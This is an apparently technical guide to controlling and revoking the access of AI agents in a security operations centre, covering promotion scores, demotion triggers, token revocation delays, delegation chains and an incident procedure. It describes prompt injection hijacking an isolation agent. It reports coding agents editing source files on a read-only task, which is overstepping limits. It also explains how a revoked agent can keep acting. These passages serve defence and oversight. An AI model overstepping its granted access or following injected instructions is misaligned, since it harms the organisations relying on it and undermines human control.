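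Besides accuracy, the framework requires a security check, evidence of business value, a record without critical incidents and approval from named people. Its one practical example is an unnamed healthcare IT team that approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations without changes. The account doesn't give the number of recommendations or how many later proved wrong, so it offers little evidence about the agent's error rate.

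AWS bases promotion on a score over the last 50 actions. If every tool call counts as an action, the isolation agent fills that window in 100 seconds, mostly with searches, so the company should count isolations separately. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, and safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency share the rest. An agent with 84% accuracy and full marks elsewhere scores 0.25 × 84 + 75 = 96, which is just enough for the highest level, where it has full access and its actions are reviewed afterwards. Safety has its own minimum but accuracy doesn't. A company can change these settings, and it should add a minimum for accuracy if the agent isolates machines.

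### Why approved actions may not predict unapproved ones

An agent's clean record under human approval depends partly on the analysts who review its proposals. Suppose the agent proposes 64 isolations, analysts reject four as wrong, and the other 60 are correct. A report of completed isolations would show no errors, although about 6% of the agent's proposals were wrong. Counting rejected proposals fixes this only if analysts review proposals carefully. At the "Junior" level, the Cloud Security Alliance's framework measures accuracy by how many recommendations people accept, so careless approval would help an agent gain permission to act without approval.

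Waiting for approval can also change a case, because more evidence may arrive during the 12 minutes an analyst takes. An agent acting within seconds would not see that evidence. The company can estimate the effect by having analysts judge a sample of old proposals using only the evidence available when the agent made them.

Promotion also changes attackers' incentives. While a person checks every isolation, an attacker gains little by tricking the agent into proposing a wrong one. Once the agent acts alone, the same trick disconnects a machine, so attempts may start only after the promotion. The error bound applies to future alerts only if they resemble past ones, and 60 ordinary alerts provide almost no evidence of how the agent would handle an intruder who has studied it. The company has to test that case with its own hostile text, and rely on the target and quantity limits where the tests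 are inadequate.

### Expiry dates and demotion

The isolation policy expires on 31 December 2026. An expiry date makes somebody reconsider a permission even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas a trigger works only if somebody notices the event.

When the grant lapses, the gateway can send every isolation to a person for approval until the owner renews it, so the company doesn't have to halt the agent. The gateway should make this switch by its own clock, without waiting for someone to change a setting. At about $2,280 for each delayed isolation, a week of this fallback costs the company around $10,500, which gives the owner a reason to act. Requiring approval for searches too would stop the agent in practice, so the company could let it keep reading for two weeks and then pause it. The company should also avoid setting the grant to expire on New Year's Eve, when the owner is probably on holiday.

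An owner who renews a permission yearly has about 240 isolations to judge, compared with only 60 for quarterly renewal. A permission with a large blast radius still needs the shorter period, even though each review will have less evidence. Each renewal should record the number of proposals, the known errors, the results of planted alerts and any changes to the agent since the last decision. Without this record, the owner may start renewing the permission out of habit.

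For demotion, the company has to choose how many wrong isolations in a quarter are too many. This table gives the chance that each trigger fires in a quarter of 60 isolations:

| Trigger | If the true error rate is 1% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong isolation | 45% | 95% |
| Two | 12% | 81% |
| Three | 2% | 58% |

Demoting the agent after two wrong isolations looks like a reasonable compromise for workstations. For a server, one should be enough. Two wrong isolations cost $1,000, while requiring approvals for three months costs about $136,800 in delay. The errors matter mainly because they may indicate an attack or a faulty change, so the company could demote the agent at once and give the owner two days to find the cause, at a cost of about $3,000.

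AWS also requires an agent to score five points above a level's minimum to enter it, but moves it back down only when its score falls to the minimum, which prevents it from switching back and forth. AWS demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls too low or the system detects injected instructions. Demoting an agent whenever injected instructions are detected suits a SOC badly, because attackers' text is part of the agent's normal work. If an intruder put a familiar injection phrase in a file name and the agent searched for that name, the detector might demote the agent and slow every later isolation. The gateway could instead hold the affected alert for an analyst, and demote the agent only if it followed the injected instruction.

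The Cloud Security Alliance's framework automatically demotes top-level agents after any significant incident. In *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, Woodruff (2026) describes the framework he created and does not limit the rule to the top level. *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), an article by the compliance software company RuleMesh, gives more detail in its summary. A critical incident sends an agent back to the lowest level, and three minor incidents within an evaluation period move it down one level. If the evaluation period were a quarter and every wrong isolation counted as a minor incident, an isolation agent with a 5% error rate would keep its level under the three-incident rule in about 40% of quarters.

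### After a model change

According to RuleMesh's summary, the framework resets an agent's evaluation completely when the underlying model changes. If the isolation agent had to start again as an "Intern", it would need at least six weeks before it could act alone again. During that time, people would have to make or approve about 28 isolations, and the delays would cost about $63,000. A company that changed models several times a year would rarely benefit from automatic isolation.

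RuleMesh's own test shows why some re-evaluation is still necessary. In March 2026, RuleMesh gave three coding agents, each with a different model, the same task of checking an application against 118 data protection requirements. All three found the same critical gaps. The task was meant to be read-only, but two of the agents edited source files, which a comparison of their findings alone would not have revealed. The agents also differed in the software around the model, so the edits can't be attributed to the models alone.

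The company can use a shorter process than a full reset. It runs the new model on last quarter's 60 alerts without letting it isolate anything, and analysts examine each case where its choice differs from the old model's. This comparison misses mistakes that both models make, so the company adds planted alerts, some with injected instructions. An analyst then approves isolations for two weeks, which costs about $21,000. Only about nine isolations will occur in that time, which is enough to reveal a serious fault but not a small rise in errors.

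### Changes in behaviour without a change of permission

An agent can start acting differently while its permissions stay the same. Someone may edit its prompt to favour isolation in doubtful cases, or a tool may begin to return different data. Changes to detection rules can also affect what the agent does. Rule 5 lets the agent isolate a workstation only while the workstation has a fresh, high-severity alert. If an engineer raises a noisy detection from medium to high severity, many more workstations become eligible for isolation, even though rule 5 is unchanged.

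Microsoft's triage agent ignores alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved, so a new rule can narrow what the agent examines without any visible change to its permissions. Setup turns off the built-in rules that would cause this, but if an engineer later adds a custom rule that resolves phishing reports, the agent will stop examining them.

AWS treats some of these changes like a software release. Each change to a prompt, a configuration or a tool definition starts a test in a separate environment, and one unauthorised tool call in a hostile test case blocks the release. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so passing a test once proves little. If an injected instruction succeeds one time in ten, testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. AWS doesn't list changes to detection rules or the agent's memory as triggers, so the tests should also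 run on a schedule.

Memory is the easiest of these to overlook, because analysts can change it in their ordinary work. Microsoft lets them teach its triage agent about reported emails:

1. An analyst corrects the agent's verdict on an email and writes a reason. By default, the product keeps the reason only for auditing.
2. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, the product turns the reason into a lesson and shows a preview. It checks that the lesson is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback.
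3. The analyst saves the lesson. The agent then uses it as supporting evidence when it judges similar emails.
4. A feedback page lists the original verdict, the reason, the lesson, its author and whether it is in use. If an administrator rejects the lesson, the agent stops using it, but the entry stays on the page for auditors.

One of Microsoft's examples of good feedback is that emails offering shared files should come only from Contoso.com, the approved provider. The preview helps an analyst catch a lesson that misstates such a rule, but it doesn't show how the lesson would have changed past verdicts. Before saving the lesson, the analyst could search the last 90 days for emails that match it and count how many were phishing.

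The conflict check compares a new lesson only with older lessons and doesn't test whether it is true. If an analyst teaches the agent that a supplier's emails are safe, and a colleague later learns that an intruder has taken over the supplier's mailbox, an administrator may have to reject the old lesson before the colleague can save the opposite one. Rejection affects only future verdicts, so the SOC should also search for alerts that the agent closed while the lesson was in use. Microsoft describes no expiry date for lessons, and administrators can manage them only one at a time, so the company needs its own reminder to review them.

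Other Security Copilot agents handle memory differently. According to Microsoft's general guide, owners and contributors can submit feedback to an agent and later reject that feedback, but the guide describes no preview or conflict check. A company with several agents has to find out how each one learns and who can correct it.

Removing the triage agent deletes all the feedback it has received. If an administrator removes it to fix a fault and sets it up again with the same role, the new agent has the old permissions but none of the lessons from that feedback. The SOC should save a copy of the lessons before removing the agent and decide which ones to teach the new one.

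## How a revocation takes effect and how long it takes

Removing an agent, or one of its permissions, changes the record at once, but the systems the agent uses may keep accepting its requests. Suppose the isolation agent obtains a 90-minute access token at 13:59, and the identity team removes `Machine.Isolate` from the agent at 14:00. The token still lists the permission, so the endpoint product could keep isolating machines for the agent until 15:29.

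The revocation delay is the time from the decision to withdraw access until every system denies it. Here it is 89 minutes, unless the company can make the product deny access sooner.

### Why withdrawn access keeps working

The delay in this example arises because the token is self-contained, meaning that it carries everything the endpoint product needs to make a decision:

1. The sign-in service writes the agent's permissions and an expiry time into the token and signs it.
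2. At each request, the product checks the signature and expiry time, then reads the permissions from the token. It doesn't contact the sign-in service.
3. An administrator withdraws a permission. The sign-in service will leave it out of the next token, but the old token and its signature remain valid.

A token can instead be a reference, a string that means nothing by itself. The system that receives it has to look up what the token allows with the sign-in service, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes both designs and leaves the choice to each organisation's risk analysis, because looking up every token takes time and adds network traffic.

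Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, issues self-contained tokens. Software gets new access tokens by exchanging a longer-lasting credential called a refresh token. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal but doesn't affect an access token already in use. That access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, an analysis by the security firm ERNW.

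The isolation agent has no refresh token, because its software uses the application's secret to get each new access token. If the identity team cancelled an access token but not the secret, the agent could get another within seconds, and so could anyone who had copied the secret. Some systems also accept an API key, a fixed credential used instead of a token. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* warns that an agent using an API key bypasses Entra's sign-in process and access policies, so the company has to cancel the key in the system that accepts it.

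Copied tokens are less of a problem if each one works only with a private key that the client holds. However, Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, points out that an attacker who controls the client can make it sign requests without copying the key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the key in secure hardware and destroying it when the sign-in service sends a revocation message. Every request needs a new signature from that key, so destroying the key should also make previously issued tokens unusable, if the message arrives.

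An agent can also keep its access after a revocation if a system relies on an earlier check. A gateway might store the result of a permission check for a minute to save time, and keep using it after somebody withdraws the permission. Another system might check credentials only when a connection opens, so an agent that is already connected can keep sending commands.

Finally, a system may have accepted a request before the revocation but not yet carried it out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel such a request. Suppose the endpoint product queues isolation commands for machines that are switched off. If the company revokes all the agent's credentials on Friday, a workstation could still isolate itself when its user switches it on the following Monday.

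In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this problem with a small program. An agent's process scheduled an action, then received and acknowledged a request to cancel. The receiving system still accepted the action in two runs with cancellation alone, and in a run that blocked new grants of authority but left existing work alone. It refused the action in both runs with a "fence", a check at the receiving system that rejects anything sent under the old authority. The fence still worked after a restart. The test involved no commercial products, so it shows that the failure can happen and that a fence can stop it, but not how often either occurs in practice.

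### Five ways to end access sooner

| Mechanism | When access ends | What can stay active |
|---|---|---|
| Short token lifetime | When the current token expires | The secret or refresh token that obtains the next one |
| OAuth revocation endpoint | At the next request if the system looks tokens up, otherwise usually at expiry | Self-contained access tokens, copies of the secret |
| Token status check | At the next request, or when a stored answer expires | Open connections, work already accepted |
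| Pushed security event | When the event reaches the system | Tokens at systems that don't receive events |
| Refusal at a gateway | At the next request through the gateway | Credentials used without the gateway, commands already passed on |

Shortening the token lifetime is the simplest change. With five-minute tokens, the isolation agent would lose a withdrawn permission within five minutes, but it would have to contact the sign-in service twelve times an hour while it worked. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

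OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens, includes a revocation endpoint, an address where software can ask the sign-in service to cancel a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote this part of the standard mainly so that applications could cancel tokens they no longer need, for example when a user logs out. The application that owns the token makes the request and has to identify itself. This is awkward for a SOC that no longer trusts an agent, because the SOC would need the agent's credentials and a copy of the token. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft standard, would let one request that names an account start the cancellation of all its tokens.

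A success reply from the revocation endpoint is also weak evidence that a token has been revoked. The service returns the same success code for a token it has cancelled and for one that never existed, so an attempt to revoke a mistyped token appears to succeed. Lodderstedt and colleagues also accept that some servers may learn of the cancellation later than others. The standard requires services to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a service can revoke only refresh tokens, an access token can keep working after its refresh token is revoked.

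The receiving system can use a token status check, also called introspection, to find out from the sign-in service whether a token is still valid. Entra supports neither this check nor the OAuth revocation endpoint, according to ERNW. Microsoft says status checks would use too many resources at its scale because every request would need an extra query.

A sign-in service can notify other systems as soon as a change happens, such as an account being disabled, without waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile is a standard for these notices. A system that receives one can refuse a token before it expires.

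For the isolation agent, refusing its requests at the gateway is probably the fastest way to revoke a permission. The gateway can check its rules at each request, so the change doesn't have to wait for a token to expire or for Microsoft to send an event. The gateway can also remove one permission without affecting the others. But if somebody may have copied the secret and could use it to bypass the gateway, the identity team still has to replace it.

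### What Microsoft's continuous access evaluation covers

Microsoft calls its version of pushed events continuous access evaluation (CAE). For user accounts, the events include disabling or deleting the account, resetting its password and revoking its refresh tokens. Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Rules based on network addresses take effect instantly. Changes to group membership and access policies can take up to a day, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates.

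ERNW measured the delay for user accounts in the four services that Microsoft names as supporting CAE. SharePoint Online and Teams usually refused the old token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes. For Microsoft Graph, the common interface to many Microsoft services, the delay varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW ran each test only three times, which is too few to rule out a delay of the full 15 minutes.

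CAE's limited coverage is a bigger weakness than its speed. ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and could inspect 740 of them; 33 of those carried the marker for CAE support. Software requesting a token also has to opt in. A thief with an unprotected refresh token could therefore request an ordinary access token, which CAE wouldn't cancel.

The rules for software accounts are narrower. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits support to requests sent to Microsoft Graph by the service principals of a company's own applications. A service principal is the account Entra uses to represent an application. Managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft looks after, are excluded. Microsoft lists three events that trigger revocation: disabling the service principal, deleting it, or rating it as high risk. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access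 Tokens for Risky Service Principals* explains that an administrator can trigger the third by marking the account as compromised with a PowerShell command.

The isolation agent is an ordinary application with a service principal. If its software opts in to continuous access evaluation, disabling the service principal can end the agent's access to Microsoft Graph within minutes. But the agent sends its isolation requests to Defender for Endpoint, which the documentation doesn't list as covered. The identity team should assume that the agent can still use its `Machine.Isolate` permission until its token expires.

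Removing one permission is not on the list of events either, so CAE is more useful for stopping an agent than for tuning it. Opting in could even slow tuning down. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* gives CAE tokens for software accounts a lifetime of 24 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, because events are expected to end access when necessary. If the identity team removed the agent's permission to read sign-in logs through Graph and no event followed, the old token might keep that permission for a day. This is an inference from the documented lifetimes and events, so the company should test it before opting in.

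User accounts have a similar problem because their CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours. ERNW found tokens that lasted this long at only 7 of the 33 services, and a rule on how often people must sign in brought their lifetimes back to 60 to 90 minutes. Administrators can't apply that rule to an agent that uses its own identity, because blocking is the only control Microsoft offers for such agents.

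It is still unclear whether CAE covers Entra's dedicated agent identities. According to Microsoft's agent documentation, Microsoft re-evaluates access policies whenever an agent requests a token, and CAE is one of the things that can prompt a request. The documentation doesn't say that a disabled agent identity loses its current tokens early, and the workload documentation doesn't list agent identities as supported. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), which reviewed the updated guidance in September, also describes coverage only for service principals and Microsoft Graph.

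A company that uses agent identities should plan for the possibility that a disabled agent may keep its access until its token expires. It can also disable a test agent while the agent is sending harmless requests and time how long each system takes to refuse them.

### How much an agent can do during the delay

The cost of a slow revocation depends on how fast the agent works:

actions at risk = revocation delay × accepted action rate

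Only accepted actions count, since a refused request does no harm. At the isolation agent's invented rate of 30 calls a minute, the results are:

| Revocation delay | Tool calls at risk | Isolations under the hourly cap | Cost if every isolation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Up to $1,500 |
| 15 minutes | 450 | 5 | $2,500 |
| 90 minutes | 2,700 | 10 | $5,000 |
| 24 hours | 43,200 | 120 | $60,000 |

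The third column assumes that the gateway enforces the cap of five workstations in any 60 minutes. In 90 minutes, the agent could isolate five at the start and five more an hour later. Without the cap, it could use all 2,700 calls for isolations, at a cost of $1.35 million. The cap therefore reduces the possible loss by more than 99%, even though revocation takes just as long.

The cap doesn't limit searches, so a hijacked agent could still use most of the 2,700 calls to read logs. Revocation can't recover data the attacker has already taken. A thief who bypassed the gateway with a copied token would face only Microsoft's limit of 1,500 calls an hour, which would allow up to 3,000 isolations in 90 minutes.

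An hourly cap also keeps allowing more actions for as long as the credential works. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) suggests a fixed budget instead. Each credential allows n operations, after which the agent must request a new one, and the issuing service refuses if the agent's access has been revoked. However fast the agent works, it can carry out at most n operations after the revocation. This limit held in all 120 of the paper's experimental runs. A budget of five isolations would reduce the maximum number of isolations during a 24-hour delay from 120 to five. As with the hourly cap, a single counter would have to cover every copy of the credential.

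Michał Piszczek, whose essay *Token Revocation Is Not an Endpoint* Lane describes in detail, coined the name "revocation exposure". His full version multiplies the delay, the action rate and the average irreversible impact of an action. When nobody can estimate the impact honestly, he recommends leaving it out and reporting the number of actions at risk. His idea was public by August 2026, but he may not have been the first to make the calculation, because *The Bureaucracy of Speed* had already multiplied an agent's speed by its token's lifetime in March.

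The third factor is hard to use with an agent that does many kinds of work. If 2,699 of its 2,700 calls are searches and one isolates the payroll server, the average impact is small even though the damage is large. The company should calculate the exposure separately for each class of action.

The formula also counts only the time after somebody decides to withdraw access, and a hijacked agent can do harm long before that. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells identity security products. Respondents often said they took a day or longer to detect an AI tool or agent reading data outside its intended scope. At 30 calls a minute, an agent makes 43,200 calls in a day, 16 times as many as in a 90-minute revocation delay. A company in that position would gain more from faster detection than from faster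 revocation.

In the same survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations revoked access on a schedule or left it until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. Some could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end a running session.

These figures come from Delinea, a vendor with an interest in the problem, and the news report gives no sample size. According to the report, 99.7% of the leaders had a formal policy on the data AI tools could reach, but ISACA found that only 38% of organisations had a comprehensive AI policy. The questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that Delinea's respondents were unusual or counted much looser documents as policies.

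### Measuring the delay

A company can measure its own revocation delay with a test that Lane takes from Piszczek. The tester issues a credential, uses it through every route the agent has, revokes it, and keeps sending requests until each route refuses them. The tester then checks open connections, queued jobs and any credentials created with the first one. Piszczek also wants the test repeated with faults, such as a lost notification or a server whose clock is wrong.

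For the isolation agent, the routes include the endpoint product, the log search system, the ticket system and the gateway. The tester can aim the isolation requests at a spare workstation. The revocation delay is the time the slowest route takes to refuse the agent. If three of the systems take ten seconds and the endpoint product takes 80 minutes, the delay is 80 minutes, and an average of about 20 minutes would be misleading.

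The measured delay also depends on how long the current token has left. If the agent renews a 90-minute token only when it expires, an agent revoked at a random moment keeps its access for another 45 minutes on average. A single test could show a delay of only five minutes if the token was about to expire. The tester should revoke access just after a renewal to find the longest delay.

Zhu and Wang's method allows three results: the old authority has ended, something is still using it, or nobody can tell. A system that doesn't respond counts as the third result, so if the ticket system times out during the test, the company shouldn't record that as a refusal.

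### Withdrawing access from a chain of agents

An agent that hands work to others also gives them some of its authority. If the isolation agent and its three helpers each make 30 calls a minute, they put 10,800 calls at risk in 90 minutes. The company has to decide which helpers should lose access along with the isolation agent.

Suppose the isolation agent and a phishing agent both use a search agent to find machines that hold a suspicious file. If the company revokes the isolation agent's right to use the search agent, a system that automatically cuts off everything further down the chain would stop the search agent and interrupt the phishing work. A revocation can also stop too little. Suppose only the isolation agent uses a malware agent, which calls an outside provider's agent. A revocation that covers only the company's own systems would leave the provider's agent running.

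Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for both cases. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow, starting from a trusted source of authority, such as the company's administrator. If G is the whole graph and e is the delegation to withdraw, the agents that should lose access are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from the trusted source by following arrows, and the backslash means "leaving out". An agent loses access only if every route to it used the withdrawn delegation. The search agent keeps its access because a route through the phishing agent remains, while the malware agent and the provider's agent lose theirs.

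When the company withdraws several delegations, it has to run this calculation on all of them together. If it withdraws both delegations to the search agent but checks each one separately against the original graph, each check finds the other route and leaves the search agent active. Removing both delegations from the graph before checking gives the right answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random graphs, checking delegations separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

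Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Cutting off every agent further down the chain was exactly right in 35.7% of cases, and limiting the cut-off to one organisation's systems was exactly right in 49.0%. The second method missed agents in all 880 cases where the correct answer included another organisation's agents. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the percentages don't measure how often a SOC would meet these errors. Their rule also assumes that one valid route is enough to authorise an agent. A company that requires two agents to authorise a helper jointly would need a different rule.

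A shared agent that keeps its access also needs a rule for which current tasks to drop. Zhu and Wang let it continue a task only if it switches to a separate authority that is sufficient by itself. The search agent could therefore finish a search that the phishing agent had requested, but it would have to abandon one that only the isolation agent had requested, because continuing would use authority that the company had withdrawn.

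A revocation also has to reach every helper. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) summarises an existing design called *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, in which each parent agent regularly sends proof that it is still active, and its helpers lose their authority when the proofs stop. If a helper keeps its authority for 30 seconds after the last proof, it can make 15 more calls at the isolation agent's speed. This design works without a message to every helper, but a parent that crashes would also stop its helpers, and the company must make sure that a revoked parent can't keep sending proofs.

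Expiry times provide a fallback if revocation messages fail. Like AgentCap, *Agent Authenticator* lets delegated authority last no longer than the authority it came from. If the isolation agent's authority expires at 15:29, the authority it delegated to its helpers must expire by then too.

Cancelling the helpers' tasks is less reliable than removing their access. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in common agent software. In A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, an operator has to cancel tasks one at a time, and the receiving agent may fail to stop. MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, lets the receiver ignore a cancellation. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework, agents that have already received a message carry on after a cancellation. A company should therefore rely on the systems that carry out the agents' actions to refuse those actions, and use cancellation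 only to clear up leftover tasks.

### When the checking service fails

Faster revocation usually makes the agent depend on another service. If the gateway has to check each token's status and the checking service goes down, the gateway can either refuse every request (failing closed) or let the agent continue on old information (failing open).

Suppose the service is available 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 8.8 hours a year. The isolation agent isolates about 240 machines a year, so an average of 0.24 isolations a year would fall within those hours. If the gateway fails closed, a person has to handle these isolations. At the earlier average of $2,280 for a 12-minute delay, the delays would cost about $550 a year. Even with a 45-minute wait at night, they would cost only about $2,050 a year.

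That average assumes that outages and attacks are unrelated. An intruder who could take the checking service offline would do so just before spreading ransomware, and a gateway that fails closed would then disable the agent. If the gateway fails open, an intruder who has hijacked the agent could take the service offline to prevent the company from revoking the agent's access.

For up to 15 minutes, the gateway could accept workstation isolations under the last permission it confirmed. After that, it would send new requests to a person. The hourly cap would limit a hijacked agent to isolating five workstations in that time, at a cost of $2,500, which is roughly the cost of delaying one correct isolation by 12 minutes. Requests to read employees' email shouldn't get the same grace period, because the company can't reverse the exposure.

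The gateway should also treat stored refusals differently from stored approvals. A stored approval becomes dangerous if somebody withdraws the permission during the outage, but a stored refusal is still safe to apply. If the gateway keeps its list of revoked identities on its own disk, it may not receive new revocations during an outage, but it can still enforce earlier ones.

Legant, a small open-source authorisation project, lets the receiving system choose among three ways to handle revocation. The system can check the database at every call, so a revoked token fails at the next request, but all other tokens also fail if the database is unreachable. It can instead download a signed list of revoked tokens at intervals. A revocation then takes effect within one interval, plus up to five seconds because the server stores a copy of the list, but the system can keep working between downloads.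 The system can also rely on token expiry alone.

Short token lifetimes make agents more vulnerable to sign-in service outages, because agents need the service to renew their tokens. If every agent renews its token only at expiry, a ten-minute outage would interrupt about one in six agents with 60-minute tokens and all agents with five-minute tokens. Renewing early helps, but a five-minute token would still expire during a ten-minute outage.

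A lost push event is harder to notice because the agent keeps working and nobody receives an error. With a 24-hour token, the agent could keep its access for up to a day. To catch this, the company can regularly send test events for a dummy account and raise an alarm if a system still accepts that account's token after 15 minutes.

Reversing a mistaken revocation also takes time. After an administrator re-enables a user account, Microsoft expects access to return in about 15 minutes in SharePoint Online and Teams, and in 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange Online. An agent that reads reported emails through a user account could therefore miss more than half an hour of them, even if the account was disabled for only one minute.

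## Withdrawing an agent's access during an incident

An analyst who sees an agent misbehaving usually has to act before knowing the cause. Revoking too little access may leave an intruder with a way in, but revoking too much removes part of the defence. A procedure agreed in advance lets the analyst start with a small restriction and revoke more access as evidence comes in.

### The procedure

1. Recognise the problem. Compare the agent's recent actions with its usual rate, and check one or two of its targets by hand.
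2. Choose how much to withdraw. Pick the smallest response that would contain the worst cause still plausible.
3. Stop new actions at the gateway, which can refuse the very next request.
4. Cancel queued work. This covers requests waiting for approval, commands waiting for machines that are switched off, and tasks the agent has given to other agents.
5. Disable the identity if somebody may have copied its credentials, or if the agent can reach any system without the gateway.
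6. Replace the secrets that the agent's software held, and any passwords or keys in data that an attacker may have read through it.
7. Send a harmless request through every route and confirm that each system refuses it.
8. Preserve evidence. Copy the agent's prompts, tool results and memory, and the rules in force at the time.
9. Reverse the harmful actions. Release the wrongly isolated machines and reopen the wrongly closed alerts.
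10. Restore access in stages.

The order changes if somebody has stolen a credential. The thief can use it without going through the gateway, so the identity team should disable the identity and replace the secret first.

To preserve evidence during an incident, an analyst should disable an agent and never delete it, because deletion can destroy its memory and settings. The analyst should also copy the evidence before releasing any machines, because people overwrite traces on a machine when they start using it again.

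### Five responses compared

| Response | When it takes effect | What it leaves active | Damage to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval | Next request through the gateway | Searches, stolen credentials | Each isolation waits for a person |
| Remove one permission | Next request through the gateway | Every other permission | People do that operation by hand |
| Pause the agent | When its software stops | Credentials, queued commands | People do all of its work |
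| Disable its identity | New tokens stop at once | Current tokens, queued commands | The same, and restarting takes longer |
| Block all agents | New tokens stop at once | Current tokens, agents outside the block | Every blocked agent's work stops |

Disabling an agent's identity removes its access more completely than requiring approval for its actions, but it can take longer to stop the next action because a system may accept the agent's current token until it expires. The analyst can do both, starting by requiring approval at the gateway.

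Pausing the isolation agent costs more than requiring approval for its actions. With approval required, the agent still gathers the evidence, and the wait costs the company $2,280 on average under the invented values used earlier. If the agent is paused and an analyst needs 30 minutes to investigate and isolate a machine by hand, the average cost is 0.95 × 30 × $200 = $5,700.

The cause determines which response is enough:

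| Cause | Signs | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent | Errors begin soon after a change to the model, a prompt, a tool or a detection rule. The wrong targets have something harmless in common. | Require approval |
| Manipulated agent | Errors follow the reading of one file or email, which contains instructions. The actions would help an intruder. | Remove the permission being misused, or pause the agent |
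| Stolen credential | The endpoint product logs requests that the gateway never passed on, or that came from an unfamiliar address or while the agent was idle. | Disable the identity and replace the secret |

Requiring approval for an agent's actions is a weak response to manipulation, because the agent can still read data for the attacker and give the approver misleading explanations. Pausing the agent is safer if it can read anything sensitive, but this does not stop an attacker who has stolen its credentials. Microsoft says that pausing a Security Copilot agent temporarily stops its operations, and does not mention any effect on its credentials.

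Blocking all agents makes sense when several misbehave at once, or when the fault may be in something they share, such as a model or a tool. Under the division of authority set out earlier, only the SOC manager or the security chief may do it.

Microsoft's six agent detections arrive too late for a fast decision, because Microsoft classes them all as "offline", meaning that they run after the event. They include unfamiliar resource access, sudden increases in sign-ins and failed access attempts. An agent that isolates healthy machines with its usual account might trigger none of them, so the hourly count of isolations is a better alarm for that fault.

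### What Microsoft lets an administrator block

Microsoft documents three scopes for disabling Entra agent identities. The middle scope uses a blueprint, the parent definition from which a company creates individual agent identities.

| Scope | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One identity | New tokens for that agent | All other agents |
| One blueprint | Every agent created from it, and the creation of more | Agents from other blueprints |
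| Whole organisation | New tokens for all agent identities | Creation of new identities, unless the company blocks that separately |

An administrator can also select several identities in a list and disable them together, which helps when the suspect agents come from different blueprints.

The block across the organisation uses Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides whether to issue a token. A full block needs three policies. The first blocks agents that sign in with their own identity, the second blocks agents that work through a user account, and the third stops people from signing in to agents or starting actions through them. Microsoft says the third policy does not affect autonomous work or calls between agents, so that policy alone would not stop an agent that works unprompted.

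Even all three together would miss the isolation agent. It is registered as an ordinary application and Microsoft treats it as one, so a policy that covers "all agent identities" doesn't include it. In an emergency, the invented company could block every agent identity and lose its triage agent while the isolation agent kept isolating machines. The company needs a list of agents that it must disable separately.

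Microsoft lists these side effects of disabling agent identities:

- Agents already in use may start to fail.
- Microsoft products that expect agent identities may fail, or fall back to ordinary application accounts that are harder to recognise as agents.
- The help desk and the SOC may get more tickets, because some features fail without an obvious error.
- Teams may build their next agents on ordinary application accounts to avoid the block.

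The last effect makes the next emergency harder, since those agents would escape the same block.

When an administrator clicks the button to confirm that an agent is compromised, Entra sets the agent's risk to high. This blocks the agent only if the company already has a policy against high-risk agents, so the administrator may wrongly assume the agent is blocked. The "disable" button works without such a policy.

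Microsoft recommends running the three policies in report-only mode first, in which Entra records what they would have blocked but lets everything through. An administrator can't wait for those results during an attack. The instructions also say to set each new policy to report-only before creating it, so someone following them for the first time during an incident would end up with three policies that blocked nothing.

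The company should therefore create the policies now and leave them in report-only mode for at least a month, so that the results include monthly jobs. Somebody then only has to switch them on in an emergency. That person needs the Conditional Access Administrator role, which an Agent ID Administrator doesn't automatically have, so the night rota should include someone who holds it.

### Healthy machines at 03:00

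Suppose the isolation agent starts isolating healthy workstations at 03:00. One analyst is on shift, and the SOC manager is on call at home and needs 45 minutes to start work. Nobody is using the affected machines, so no employee calls the help desk. The times and numbers are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The agent isolates the first healthy workstation. |
| 03:04 | The agent sends its fifth isolation, which fills the hourly cap. The gateway holds the next request and pages the analyst. |
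| 03:08 | The analyst sets the gateway to require approval for every isolation. The gateway pages the SOC manager. |
| 03:10 | The analyst rejects 12 held requests and cancels one isolation that was waiting for a sleeping laptop. |
| 03:15 | The analyst compares the gateway's log with the endpoint product's log. They match, so a stolen credential is unlikely. |
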